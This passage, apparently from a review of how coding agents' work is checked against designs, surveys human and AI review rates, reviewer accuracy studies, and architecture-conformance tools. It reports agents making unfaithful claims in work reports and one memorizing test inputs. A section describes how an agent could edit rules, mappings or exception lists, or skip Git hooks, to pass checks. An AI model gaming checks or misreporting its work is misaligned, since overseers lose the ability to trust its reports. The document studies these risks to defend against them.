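These rates are far below the 34% of working repairs that broke a constraint in SWE-Gate, but most commits, unlike SWE-Gate's tasks, give the author no reason to break a rule. The repositories also contain only committed code, so a violation that a developer caught in the chat would not appear. The low rate is still evidence that agents do not constantly break explicit import rules in maintained projects.

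### How much agent work people review

On GitHub, agents often submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can discuss before the project accepts them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and 22.7% were reviewed only by AI agents, so a person took part in reviewing only about 16%.

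In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. This comparison doesn't support the conclusion that people accept agents' work without checking it. The overall figure for agents is lower largely because it includes other repositories, where review of any kind is less common.

In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted nearly all other comments as human review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so even their review figures overstate how often someone examined the code.

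A developer may read an agent's changes and merge them without writing anything, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody reviewed them. A person who does comment may be the one who gave the agent the task, in which case the review isn't independent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) therefore measures separately whether any human reviewed a merged change and whether someone other than its author did.

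When people do review agents' code, they seem to spend somewhat more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean reviewers were more careful or the code needed more correction.

A pull request's description may also influence reviewers. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that five agents wrote descriptions in distinct styles, which were associated with differences in reviewers' engagement, response times and merge rates. Duma and colleagues cite a study by Gong and colleagues in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often, and took longer to merge them, when the description didn't match the code. Reviewers may have noticed some of the mismatches, but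 those pull requests could also have been worse in other ways.

Developers report being stricter than these records suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review pull requests by humans and by AI. About 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If doubts remained after review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. With AI-written changes, they were also less inclined to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence and more inclined to rely on working through the critical cases themselves.

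The survey and the GitHub records don't necessarily conflict. Reviewers can be strict about the changes they examine while many other changes are accepted unread, and the respondents may not work on the projects that Duma and colleagues studied. But developers may also be less cautious than they say. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as written by a human or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

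## How well AI reviewers detect divergence

When nobody has time to read an agent's work, another model can read it instead. An AI reviewer is a language model asked to judge work that it or another model has produced. It can approve faulty work or reject sound work, and the usual measures keep these errors apart:

- False acceptance rate, *a* = (faulty work accepted) / (all faulty work)
- False rejection rate, *r* = (sound work rejected) / (all sound work)
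- Youden's *J* = 1 − *a* − *r*

*J* is the share of faulty work the reviewer rejects minus the share of sound work it rejects. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that approves everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores 0.

### Ten models as reviewers

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten recent models as reviewers. The code came from BOBA-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out 20 requests in a row on a Python project while hidden tests grade each one. From each model's runs, they took 109 implementations that the agent had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations.

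The researchers removed anything from the project history that could identify the author. A reviewer could read the code, write and run its own tests, and make up to 60 model calls before it accepted, rejected or abstained.

| Reviewer | Faulty work accepted | Sound work rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
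| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

(Reviews that ended without a verdict count as neither acceptance nor rejection, which lowers *J* for the two GLM models.)

Seven of the models approved nearly everything. The three GPT models rejected much more, but rejected sound work almost as often as faulty work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and was right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

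Within pairs, the verdicts depended little on the fault. GPT-6 Astra rejected the faulty version and accepted the sound one in 8.6% of pairs. Its overall rates imply that it did the reverse in about 7% and gave both versions the same verdict in most of the rest. It seems to have been reacting to the request, or to something else the two versions shared. Claude Opus 5.5 got 18.8% of pairs the right way round and about 4% the wrong way round, so when its two verdicts differ, they give some information about which version is faulty.

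Even when reviewers ran the code, their tests rarely distinguished the faulty version from the sound one. The tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but at most 13% of any reviewer's test suites failed on the faulty version and passed on the sound one.

Some of these faults were hard to find. The agents had usually tested the work and judged it finished. In Cuadron and Gupta's wider analysis of failures, the most common cause for nine of the ten models was breaking existing behavior that the request didn't mention. A reviewer who concentrates on the request can easily miss this.

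The specifications may also be partly to blame. In a separate trial, four models wrote tests from the specifications alone, and the developers' own correct code passed only 30% to 56% of those test suites. Either the models misread the specifications or some specifications allowed more than one behavior. A reviewer can't detect a departure from a requirement that the text leaves open. Three models had approved every specification as sufficient, but no human had reviewed them. Still, agents working from the same specifications completed 66% to 84% of the requests, so the text must usually have been sufficient.

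### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval also depends on how much of the work is faulty to begin with. If the faulty share is *q*, the faulty share of approved work is:

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes and 200 are faulty, a failure rate within the range in BOBA-Bench. At the rates above, Claude Opus 5.5 would approve 154 of the faulty changes and 738 of the 800 sound ones. About 17.3% of the approved changes would be faulty, compared with 20% before review. GPT-6 Astra would approve 81 faulty changes and 333 sound ones, which leaves 19.5% faulty, and it would send back 467 sound changes for repair.

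A rejection can be more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 would reject about 108 changes, of which 46 (42%) would be faulty, so a person with time to inspect only some of the work could reasonably start with the changes it rejects. Of the changes GPT-6 Astra rejects, only 20% would be faulty, so its rejections don't help anyone decide what to inspect.

Correct work can survive false rejections. Cuadron and Gupta told agents about their real failures but also falsely rejected some correct submissions, chosen at random. The work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. Falsely rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed projects by at most 2 percentage points, but falsely rejecting half of them canceled most of the benefit of checking. GPT-6 Astra has a higher false rejection rate than that and also misses four faults in ten.

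### Short functions and longer prompts

Reviewers do much better on small pieces of code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The models had to decide from the written requirement alone, without tests, whether the code met it. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy solutions and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones when asked for only a yes or no. That gives a *J* of about 0.71, even though GPT-4o is far older than any model in BOBA-Bench.

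Jin and Chen then made the prompt more demanding. One version asked for a verdict and an explanation. Another asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code. The table shows the share of correct HumanEval solutions that three of the models rejected.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
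| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

False acceptance fell only a little because it was already low. GPT-4o's *J* dropped from 0.71 to 0.27. Asking for an explanation didn't make every model stricter, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected slightly less often. But when the prompt also asked for a fix, all three models rejected more often than they did with a plain question.

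The prompts ask for the verdict first, so longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the change. A request for corrections may itself suggest that something needs correcting. An agent asked to "review this and fix the problems" is likely to report some problems that don't exist.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 model-written explanations for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48.2% were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14.1% added a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% were claims of a boundary mistake, such as < in place of ≤, and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

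When the models rejected buggy code under the longest prompt, they nearly always described the right symptom, which could be as vague as "incorrect output". They identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks. An agent that repairs code based on such a review may change the wrong thing.

One remedy is to test the reviewer's proposed fix against the original solution. When a model rejected a solution, Jin and Chen ran both versions, and they overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or broke something. Averaged over the five models, false rejection on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptance rose by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any model on any of the three task sets. But the procedure ran the benchmark's own tests, which largely determine whether a solution is correct.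 A team with tests that good would need the reviewer less, so the improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

### Judging a specification against the request

A reviewer can also look for the earlier kind of error, in which the specification itself doesn't match what the user wanted. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had agents turn programming problems written in English into formal specifications for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. A formal specification has one part defining the valid inputs and another defining the acceptable outputs.

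In one of the paper's examples, the request is for the first position of a number in a sorted list, but a faulty specification accepts any position that contains the number. If the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number is 20, the specification would accept the position of any 20, including the last.

The researchers made the specifications executable and ran them on test cases from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Some of the cases were "hacks", inputs that competitors had written to break each other's solutions. The tests exposed 191 specifications by GPT-5.3-Codex that compiled but were faulty. When the same model judged its own specifications, it accepted 49 of the 191 faulty ones (25.7%).

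This is much better than the false acceptance rates in BOBA-Bench, but a false acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how well a judge tells faulty work from sound work. For example, GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of the faulty implementations in BOBA-Bench but was still close to guessing.

Many of GPT-5.3-Codex's faulty specifications were for problems it could solve. The researchers could also check its ordinary Python programs for 187 of the problems where its specification was faulty, and it had solved 153 of them. A working program therefore doesn't guarantee that the specification written for the same problem is right.

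### Checking the claims in a work report

The best results come from a narrower task. Yang and colleagues, who found at least one unfaithful claim in more than a third of the work reports they sampled, also built a detector for such claims. FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the log of the work before it, and then:

1. picks out the claims that the log could confirm or contradict;
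2. compares each claim with the log, guided by the known types of false claim, such as work credited to the wrong file;
3. labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason.

The comparison method used the same model, reports and logs, but its only prompt was "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Yang and colleagues scored both methods on 2,356 human-labeled claims from 409 reports. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. F1 combines precision (the share of a method's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the real cases it finds).

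| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unflagged claims that were unfaithful | 3.3% | 9.8% |

About one in five claims was unfaithful overall. Even with the plain request, the claims the reviewer left unflagged were half as likely to be unfaithful. In BOBA-Bench, an approval from Claude Opus 5.5 barely changes the risk.

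In one report, the agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while the plain request turned up no clear problem. FaithDetector was too strict in another case, where an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked that the file was there.

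The advantage over the plain request has several possible explanations. FaithDetector had the list of known error types and a required answer format, and it had to look for every checkable claim. The plain request allowed the reviewer to stop after mentioning a few problems, and the scoring counted any claim the reviewer didn't mention as approved. Yang and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error types.

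FaithDetector can find drift only if the agent's report includes a claim about it. In the invented tool library example, the agent reports that all five design decisions are in place, but the log contains no step that creates a `store` module, so FaithDetector can catch the false claim. If the agent had reported only that 24 tests pass, the claim would be true and FaithDetector would not detect the missing module.

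### Does it help to ask about a specific claim?

These results suggest that reviewers do better when given a specific claim and the evidence for it than when asked "is this correct?" Differences between models don't fully explain the gap, because GPT-6 Astra appears in two of the studies. Its *J* was 0.01 for whole implementations in BOBA-Bench, while Yang and colleagues' recall figures imply a *J* of about 0.56 with the plain request and 0.85 with FaithDetector.

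The biggest increase, from 0.01 to 0.56, happened when the reviewer had no list of claims to check. The plain request was also a general question, but the report already contained specific statements and the evidence about them was in the log. In BOBA-Bench, the reviewer had to work out what might be wrong and then find a way to test it.

But the tasks also differ in whether the reviewer could have known the answer. People labeled the reports' claims using the same kind of log that the detector read, and the scoring excluded claims they couldn't settle. In BOBA-Bench, tests that the reviewer never saw determined the answer. Some false claims, such as a wrong count of files, are also easy to spot.

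The results for short functions count against the simplest form of this explanation. GPT-4o reached a *J* of 0.71 on them with only a general question and the code. A short function has few places to look for a planted bug, so the amount of material a reviewer has to search may matter as much as the wording of the question. A fair test would give reviewers the same faulty implementations twice, once with the general question and once with a list of the individual commitments to check.

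Another of Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, on repair rather than review, supports the value of specific evidence. They told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 that their work had failed and let them try to fix it. With no further detail, the agents repaired about 30% of the failures in the first round and 54% to 59% after eight. One round of naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

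For design rules, the closest evidence comes from SWE-Shield, where human experts agreed with most of the AI reviewers' labels for individual constraints. This is encouraging, but agreement can be high just because one label is common, so it can't be compared with a *J*. It still seems sensible to give a reviewer the tool library's five commitments one at a time and ask for the lines of code that satisfy each. If asked which code adds a line to the audit log, for example, the reviewer has to find that code or say that it can't.

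### Self-review and review by another model

BOBA-Bench partly supports the developers who insisted that an agent must not review its own work. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The difference was 4 to 5 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5, and too small to distinguish from chance for the remaining four models.

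The GPT models also rejected less of their own sound work (14% to 34%) than of other models' sound work (45% to 61%). These differences nearly cancel, so self-review made the GPT models more lenient but not much worse at telling faulty work from sound work. They were close to guessing whether they reviewed their own work or another model's. Claude Opus 5.5 did get worse at telling the two apart when it reviewed its own work. It rejected only 9% of its own faulty implementations, so its *J* for its own work can't be higher than 0.09.

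Both differences could arise because a model misreads a request the same way when writing and reviewing, so it accepts its own mistakes and rejects sound code based on another reading. They could also arise from a preference for familiar-looking code. The reviewers weren't told who had written the code, but they may still have favored a style like their own.

Evidence that AI reviewers favor their own models is more direct in matters of taste. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same sessions, in which agents running those two models had done the same tasks. The judges picked different winners in 36 of 157 comparisons. In 29 of those 36, each judge preferred the agent running its own model, and in the other 7, each preferred the agent running the other judge's model.

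Much of this bias came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with, where the judges favored their own side in all 11 disagreements. On whether the agent had followed instructions, which is closer to conformance, the split was 3 to 2. The study covers only one pair of models, and its authors work for a company that makes a coding agent. Both judges also preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias affected close calls more than the overall result.

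Choosing a different model as the reviewer is an easy precaution, but it doesn't solve the main problem. In BOBA-Bench, other models wrote nine-tenths of the code that each model reviewed, yet the reviewers did little better than chance. In Sion and April's trial of test writing, a verifier from another company also did no better than the builder. What the reviewer has to check and the evidence it has probably matter more than which company made it.

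## Mechanical checks of code against a design

A program can check some parts of a design without a reviewer's judgment. For example, a short script can list the files that import the database library, and it will produce the same list every time it runs on the same code. But someone has to state the design in a form the program can use, and every such form omits part of the design.

### Reflexion models

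Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, described how to compare a box-and-arrow sketch of a system with its source code. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the intended modules, with an arrow from each module to every module it should use.
2. Write a mapping that assigns source files to modules.
3. Extract the actual dependencies from the code, such as which functions call which.
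4. Replace each function or file with its module, and compare the two sets of arrows.

Let H be the set of arrows in the sketch and M the set found in the code. Every arrow then gets one of three labels:

- Convergence (H ∩ M): the sketch and the code agree.
- Divergence (M \ H): the code has a link that the sketch doesn't.
- Absence (H \ M): the sketch has a link that the code doesn't.

In one trial, an expert in Unix memory management used the method to study NetBSD, an operating system whose 250,000 lines of C he didn't know. The code contained over 15,000 calls between functions, but he needed only seven lines of mapping, because one line can cover many files. One, for example, assigned every file with "pager" in its name to a module called Pager. He computed several models in an hour. An unexpected arrow from the file system to Pager led him to conclude that the file system had an optimization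 that relied on Pager's information. So a divergence can be a sensible choice that the sketch left out.

The invented tool library's design has four modules, `pages`, `store`, `audit` and `queue`, and its sketch also needs a box for the outside database library. Comparing the sketch with the agent's code gives these labels:

| Link | In the design | In the code | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pages` → `queue` | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
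| `pages` → `audit` | Yes | No | Absence |
| `pages` → `store` | Yes | No | Absence |
| `store` → database | Yes | No | Absence |
| `pages` → database | No | Yes | Divergence |

The missing audit log is an omission, so it appears only as an absence. The direct database queries are a substitution, so they appear as two absences for the missing route through `store` and a divergence for the direct access that replaced it. An absence can also mean that the agent hasn't finished, so absences are most informative after the agent has declared the task done.

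If the agent had written `store` but never called it, the link from `store` to the database would converge and the link from `pages` to `store` would still be absent. A reflexion model could therefore have shown that no demo page imported the unused services in the Angular experiment, without anyone disabling code and rerunning tests. But the result depends on which dependencies the tool extracts. One agent in the SWE-chat sessions imported a tooltip component and never displayed it, and a model built from imports would count that import as a convergence.

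One call is enough to produce an arrow, so if the site logged loans but not returns, the link to `audit` would still count as a convergence, even though the design committed to logging both. Code that nobody has mapped to a module doesn't appear in the comparison, so an agent could put direct queries in a new folder without causing a divergence.

### Dependency rules that run as tests

A team can also check one rule at a time. ArchUnit is a library for writing rules about the structure of Java programs, and its guide explains that they take the same form as ordinary unit tests. A tutorial on DZone includes a rule that only services and controllers (the classes that handle web requests) may access services:

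```java
classes()
    .that().resideInAPackage("..service..")
    .should().onlyBeAccessed()
    .byAnyPackage("..service..", "..controller..")
    .check(importedClasses);
```

If another class uses a service, the test fails. An agent that runs the project's tests will see this failure along with the others, while the code is still easy to fix.

ArchUnit rules can check calls, field accesses and subclasses as well as packages, according to ArchUnit's *Why test your architecture?*. Savcı's *How to test your Java project's architecture with ArchUnit* adds that they can check naming conventions and circular dependencies, but that the library doesn't test business logic.

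For the tool library, a rule could forbid every class outside `store` from depending on the database library. The rule would catch the direct queries but not the missing audit log, because a prohibition can't detect code that was never written. The team would need a separate check that the audit log exists and that the site writes to it.

A tool checks a rule only against the dependencies it can detect, so code can pass while breaking the rule. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checkers found, on average, 77% of the dependencies in test code. They also cite a study of three industrial projects in which architects stated kinds of rules that common tools don't cover. Links that a program creates while it runs are known to be hard to detect, and Grabowski has developers declare them by hand.

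### Tests, properties and contracts

The three-loan limit needs a check on behavior, because rules about structure can't express it. The simplest such check is an example-based test written from the specification. In this test, a member borrows three tools one at a time and then asks for a fourth, which the site must refuse.

Now suppose the site keeps a running count of each member's open loans. It adds one for a loan and subtracts one for a return. A volunteer accidentally scans the same returned drill twice, and the site subtracts twice:

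| Step | Site's count | Loans actually open |
|---|---|---|
| Member borrows three tools | 3 | 3 |
| Volunteer scans the returned drill | 2 | 2 |
| Volunteer scans it again | 1 | 2 |
| Member borrows two more tools | 3 | 4 |

The example-based test still passes, because it contains no returns. A property-based test instead checks a statement that must hold for many inputs. Here, for every sequence of operations *s* and every member *m*, it would be:

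open(*m*, *s*) ≤ 3

where open(*m*, *s*) is the number of loan records still open for *m* after *s*. A testing tool generates random sequences of loans and returns, runs them and counts the records after each step. When it finds a failure, it usually tries to shorten the sequence, in this case to seven operations. The tool can find this bug only if the person who wrote the generator allowed it to return the same item twice.

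A formal contract states what must be true before and after an operation. For a function that lends tool *t* to member *m*, it might read:

- Requires: *t* is on the shelf, and *m* has fewer than three open loans.
- Ensures: *m* has one more open loan than before, and the audit log has one more line.

A program can check these conditions each time the function runs. Alternatively, a verifier such as Verus can check a proof that the code satisfies the contract for every permitted input, not just those tested. The proof takes more work and still depends on assumptions about things outside the code, such as the database.

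The contract would expose the missing audit log, but both the contract and the property would enforce the agent's misreading of the loan limit, because they count loans instead of tools. A property written from the organizer's own sentence would count tools, and a single loan of four drills would violate it. So it makes sense for a person, or a model that hasn't read the design, to write at least the important properties from the original request.

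| Check | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion model | The modules and their intended links | What the code does when it uses a link |
| Dependency rule | A permitted or forbidden link, or a naming convention | Behavior, and usually parts that nobody built |
| Example-based test | The right result for a chosen input | Other inputs, and most internal structure |
| Property-based test | A rule that holds across many inputs | Inputs the generator never produces, and most internal structure |
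| Formal contract | The conditions before and after an operation | Anything the contract doesn't mention, and usually how the parts fit together |

You can't write the reason for a choice into any of these checks. Suppose the tool library's designer wanted `store` so that the group could later change databases without rewriting every page. An agent could give `store` a single function that accepts any database query as text and passes it on. All the arrows would converge and the dependency rule would pass, but every page would still contain queries written for one particular database. Someone who knew why the module existed would notice that it didn't serve that purpose.

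### A gate that blocks changes

The Spec Growth Engine, which Grabowski proposed in June 2026, combines several of these checks. Each component has its own specification file, which lists what the component promises to others, which components it may use and which source files belong to it. Before a change goes in, a program extracts the imports from the code and compares them with the declared links. It doesn't call a language model. It blocks the change if:

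- a source file belongs to no component;
- one component imports another without declaring it;
- the import reaches into the other component's internal files;
- the other component has no written contract.

A declared link that the code never uses produces only a warning, as does promised behavior that no test covers. In reflexion terms, a divergence blocks the change but an absence doesn't. This lets a team describe parts it will build later, but it can also let omissions through. The implementation Grabowski described in October partly makes up for this by allowing a component the status "verified" only if the engine has recorded passing tests for its acceptance criteria. A later change cancels that record.

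The gate's main check covers imports between a project's own components. The tool library's pages query the database directly through an outside library, so the gate as described might not catch those queries unless someone added a rule for them.

Grabowski's first paper illustrates the method with an online shop but reports no experiment. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* tests it on a small number-guessing game. In the first session, a person directed the models that wrote the specifications and code. The project passed all 43 tests and the gate. A reviewer model then compared the project with its written goal and identified three gaps. No test would have failed if the game had kept data between runs or used the network, both of which the goal prohibited. The third gap was behavior that the goal required but no component's contract included.

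After a revision closed those gaps, the reviewer noticed that a game that used the same secret number every time would still pass all 46 tests. No property related one run to another, an omission that is easy to overlook when each test plays a single game.

Grabowski then gave the same goal to two agent runs, one supervised and one unsupervised. The person-led session had divided the game into two components, while one agent run divided it into three and the other into four. The gate passed all three versions because it compares each version's code only with the structure described in that version's own specifications. When an agent writes its own design, the gate can show that the agent kept to the structure it chose, but not that the structure was good.

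One model played every role in these sessions, including the reviewer. Grabowski didn't run the same task without the gate or count how many departures it caught and missed. The study shows that the software works on a very small project, but its effect on drift in larger projects and developers' willingness to accept the extra work are still untested. Grabowski's claim that the gate makes drift "a structural impossibility" is too strong. If no test covers a requirement in the specification, the gate only warns about the missing test, so code that violates the requirement can still go in.

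### Comparing a design with a running system

A design may specify things that source code doesn't show. For example, the tool library's design calls for a separate process to send the reminder emails, and the imports can't show whether anyone has started it.

*Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (Mamatin and Salov, 2026) describes Archer, a prototype for Kubernetes, a system that runs and connects programs across a group of computers. The developer describes the intended services and connections in a small modeling language, and Archer compares this model with what is running. It reports mismatches in the code editor but doesn't block or repair them.

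Mamatin and Salov tested Archer on three tutorial applications: a machine-learning server, a database and a guestbook. They changed one thing at a time, in either the model or the running system, and recorded whether Archer reported it. Archer detected 55 of the 60 expected mismatches and raised one false alarm. It found all nine broken or added connections. Some of its misses involved storage, which it only partly supports.

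These results are probably optimistic, because Mamatin and Salov chose changes that matched the kinds of mismatch Archer was built to find. They didn't compare Archer with another tool, and they left out network policies and access permissions, which it can't represent. They also haven't yet tested it on large systems with faults that arose in real use, or studied whether its reports help developers.

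### Violations that nobody fixes

*Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation* (Buckley, Ali and colleagues, 2015) examines what happened after a check found violations. Experienced developers at four financial companies, most of them the architects responsible for the software, applied reflexion models to five Java systems of 38,000 to 2.2 million lines. Each spent over an hour drawing the intended architecture and examining the violations. Buckley and colleagues interviewed them again four to seven months later.

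None of the five had removed more than half of the violations, two had removed none, and they had no plans to deal with the rest. Three had changed the architectural model to fit the code, and only one had changed any code. They said that they lacked the time or staff, that new features had priority, and that the violations were too deeply embedded.

Some of the changes to the model were justified. One architect wanted all calls to go through defined interfaces, but his team told him that this would ruin the system's performance, so he changed the model. Another later decided that a flagged link, made up of 1,151 dependencies in the code, wasn't a violation. But a third, though keen to clean up the code, accepted violations largely because they were so widespread that removing them would take too much effort.

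Five people are too few to give a reliable removal rate, but other results are similar. Buckley and colleagues cite a two-year study at IBM in which researchers reported violations to the team every four or five months, and the team removed none of them. They also cite a company that adopted a formal process for removing violations, and there the number fell over the products' lifetime. That company was building a family of related products, so it may have had more reason to keep its architecture consistent.

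In *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (1997), Murphy and colleagues say that reflexion models help engineers "exploit---rather than remove---this drift" while they work on a system. The models were not originally meant for enforcement, so a team that uses them that way has to add a person responsible for resolving violations. This person needs the authority to decide whether the code or the design should change, and enough time to make sure the change is made.

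Coding agents weaken some of the reasons architects give for leaving design violations unfixed. An agent can often reroute a few calls in minutes, especially if the check fails before it has built anything else on top of them. But it can't decide whether performance matters more than a clean interface, because that depends on what the owner wants. A blocking check at least forces someone to make that decision, provided the agent can't bypass it without approval.

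### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

An agent that must pass a check can fix the code or change what the check compares it with. In the tool library, the agent could add an arrow to the design from `pages` to the database. It could also edit one line of the mapping so that the page files count as part of `store`, which would make the divergence disappear.

Loosening a rule can be very easy. The data-processing project Apache Flink keeps a list of known violations so that its ArchUnit tests don't fail on old problems. Its guide tells contributors to avoid new violations "at all costs", but also explains how to add one to the list. The contributor turns on a setting, reruns the tests and turns the setting off again, and the tests then pass. This is useful for an exception the maintainers have agreed to, but an agent with write access could do the same without asking anyone.

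Flink's guide is not evidence that agents do this, but agents do sometimes satisfy a check without doing the work, as with the "compiler" in SpecBench that memorized its test inputs. Agents may also loosen a rule without intending to cheat, because updating an outdated design and weakening an inconvenient one can require the same edit.

The Spec Growth Engine sorts changes to the design by how much they could break. A person must approve changes to the project-wide rules and the removal of any promise that other components rely on. An agent can request an exception and give a reason, but only a person can grant it, and the exception must have a named owner and an expiry date. Grabowski added these requests because, in an early run, the agent broke a rule and explained why in prose that the gate didn't read.

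This protection doesn't cover additions to a component's list of permitted dependencies. If an agent's code makes an undeclared import, the agent can declare it without approval and pass the check, as long as the other component has a contract and the import doesn't bypass it. The engine only lists the change for a person to read afterwards. If a commitment is meant to forbid a link, as the tool library's first one is, the list of permitted dependencies also needs protection.

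A more general remedy is to give the agent read-only access to the design, the rules, the mapping and the list of exceptions, as well as to the settings that determine which checks run and any tests that serve as the specification. The agent can propose changes, which the owner can accept or refuse. The final check should also run on a machine that the agent doesn't control. The Spec Growth Engine installs its gate as a step that runs before each commit, but Git, the version-control program, lets users skip such steps.

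Write-protecting the rules doesn't stop every workaround. For example, an agent could satisfy a folder-based rule without editing it by moving its page code into the `store` folder. The import checker wouldn't detect this, but a person who looked at the list of moved files probably would.

It also creates work for the owner. Three of Grabowski's later supervised runs ended with two, nine and six items waiting for a person. In the unsupervised mode, a reviewer model can resolve some of these items. In the guessing game, it accepted a change to a contract that another component relied on, but the engine still held that decision for a person to confirm or reverse. If nobody reads the queue, the agent's later work may depend on a change that the owner would have rejected.

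## Development workflows and case reports

Checking code against its design only helps if it happens while the code can still change. In the loop that OpenAI describes for Codex, the work ends when the model writes its closing message, so the user or a workflow built around the agent has to compare the code with the design. Workflows differ in who makes this comparison and which documents they use.

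### Spec Kit

In spec-driven development, a team writes a specification first, and agents derive the plan, the code and the tests from it. Spec Kit is GitHub's open-source set of commands and templates for working this way with an ordinary coding agent. The launch post from September 2025, GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, describes four phases: specify, plan, tasks and implement. The process has since grown, and GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* goes through eight commands:

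| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `constitution` | Rules for the whole project, such as a rollback plan for every database migration |
| `specify` | A specification of the change, including what must stay as it is |
| `clarify` | Answers to open questions about behavior |
| `plan` | A technical design that fits the existing architecture |
| `tasks` | A list of small pieces of work |
| `analyze` | A check that these documents agree, before the agent writes any code |
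| `implement` | Code and tests |
| `converge` | New tasks for whatever the code still lacks |

The launch post leaves verification to the developer, who is supposed to read each document before the agent moves on and then review the code in small pieces. It doesn't mention a command that compares the finished code with the documents. `converge` added one in June 2026. BenBtg (2026), in *feat*, the pull request that introduced the command, sorts gaps into four types. In the invented tool library, they could look like this:

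- Missing: the site has no audit log.
- Partial: the site logs loans but not returns.
- Contradicts: the pages query the database directly.
- Unrequested: the site has a chat page that nobody asked for.

According to GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, `converge` adds tasks for the gaps it finds, and the user alternates between `implement` and `converge` until no work remains.

Unlike the Spec Growth Engine's gate, `converge` consists of written instructions that a language model follows. Its verdict is therefore an AI reviewer's opinion, though the reviewer has specific requirements to check. BenBtg reports 2,410 passing tests, but these test Spec Kit's integrations with different coding agents. The comparison itself was tried by hand on a sample feature, which shows that it can find a gap but not how many it misses. The pull request's description also doesn't require a fresh session or a second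 model, so the agent that wrote the code may also judge it.

`converge` treats the specification, plan and task list as the only statement of what the user wants. If the specification mistakenly limits members to three loans instead of three tools, and the code follows it, the command will find no gap. If the code is right but a document is out of date, the command may add a task that makes the code worse.

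People can also report gaps themselves. Spec Kit Community describes an extension that turns a plain-language report, such as a complaint that users can't reach a finished screen, into tasks. For gaps like this, it also requires an integration test, which checks that separate parts work together.

There is little evidence that the whole process improves results. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that one team cut the time to add a new type of asset from two or three weeks to a few days. But the team had also replaced repeated coding with configuration, which could explain the saving even without Spec Kit, and Microsoft gives no comparison.

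### An auditor with a clean context

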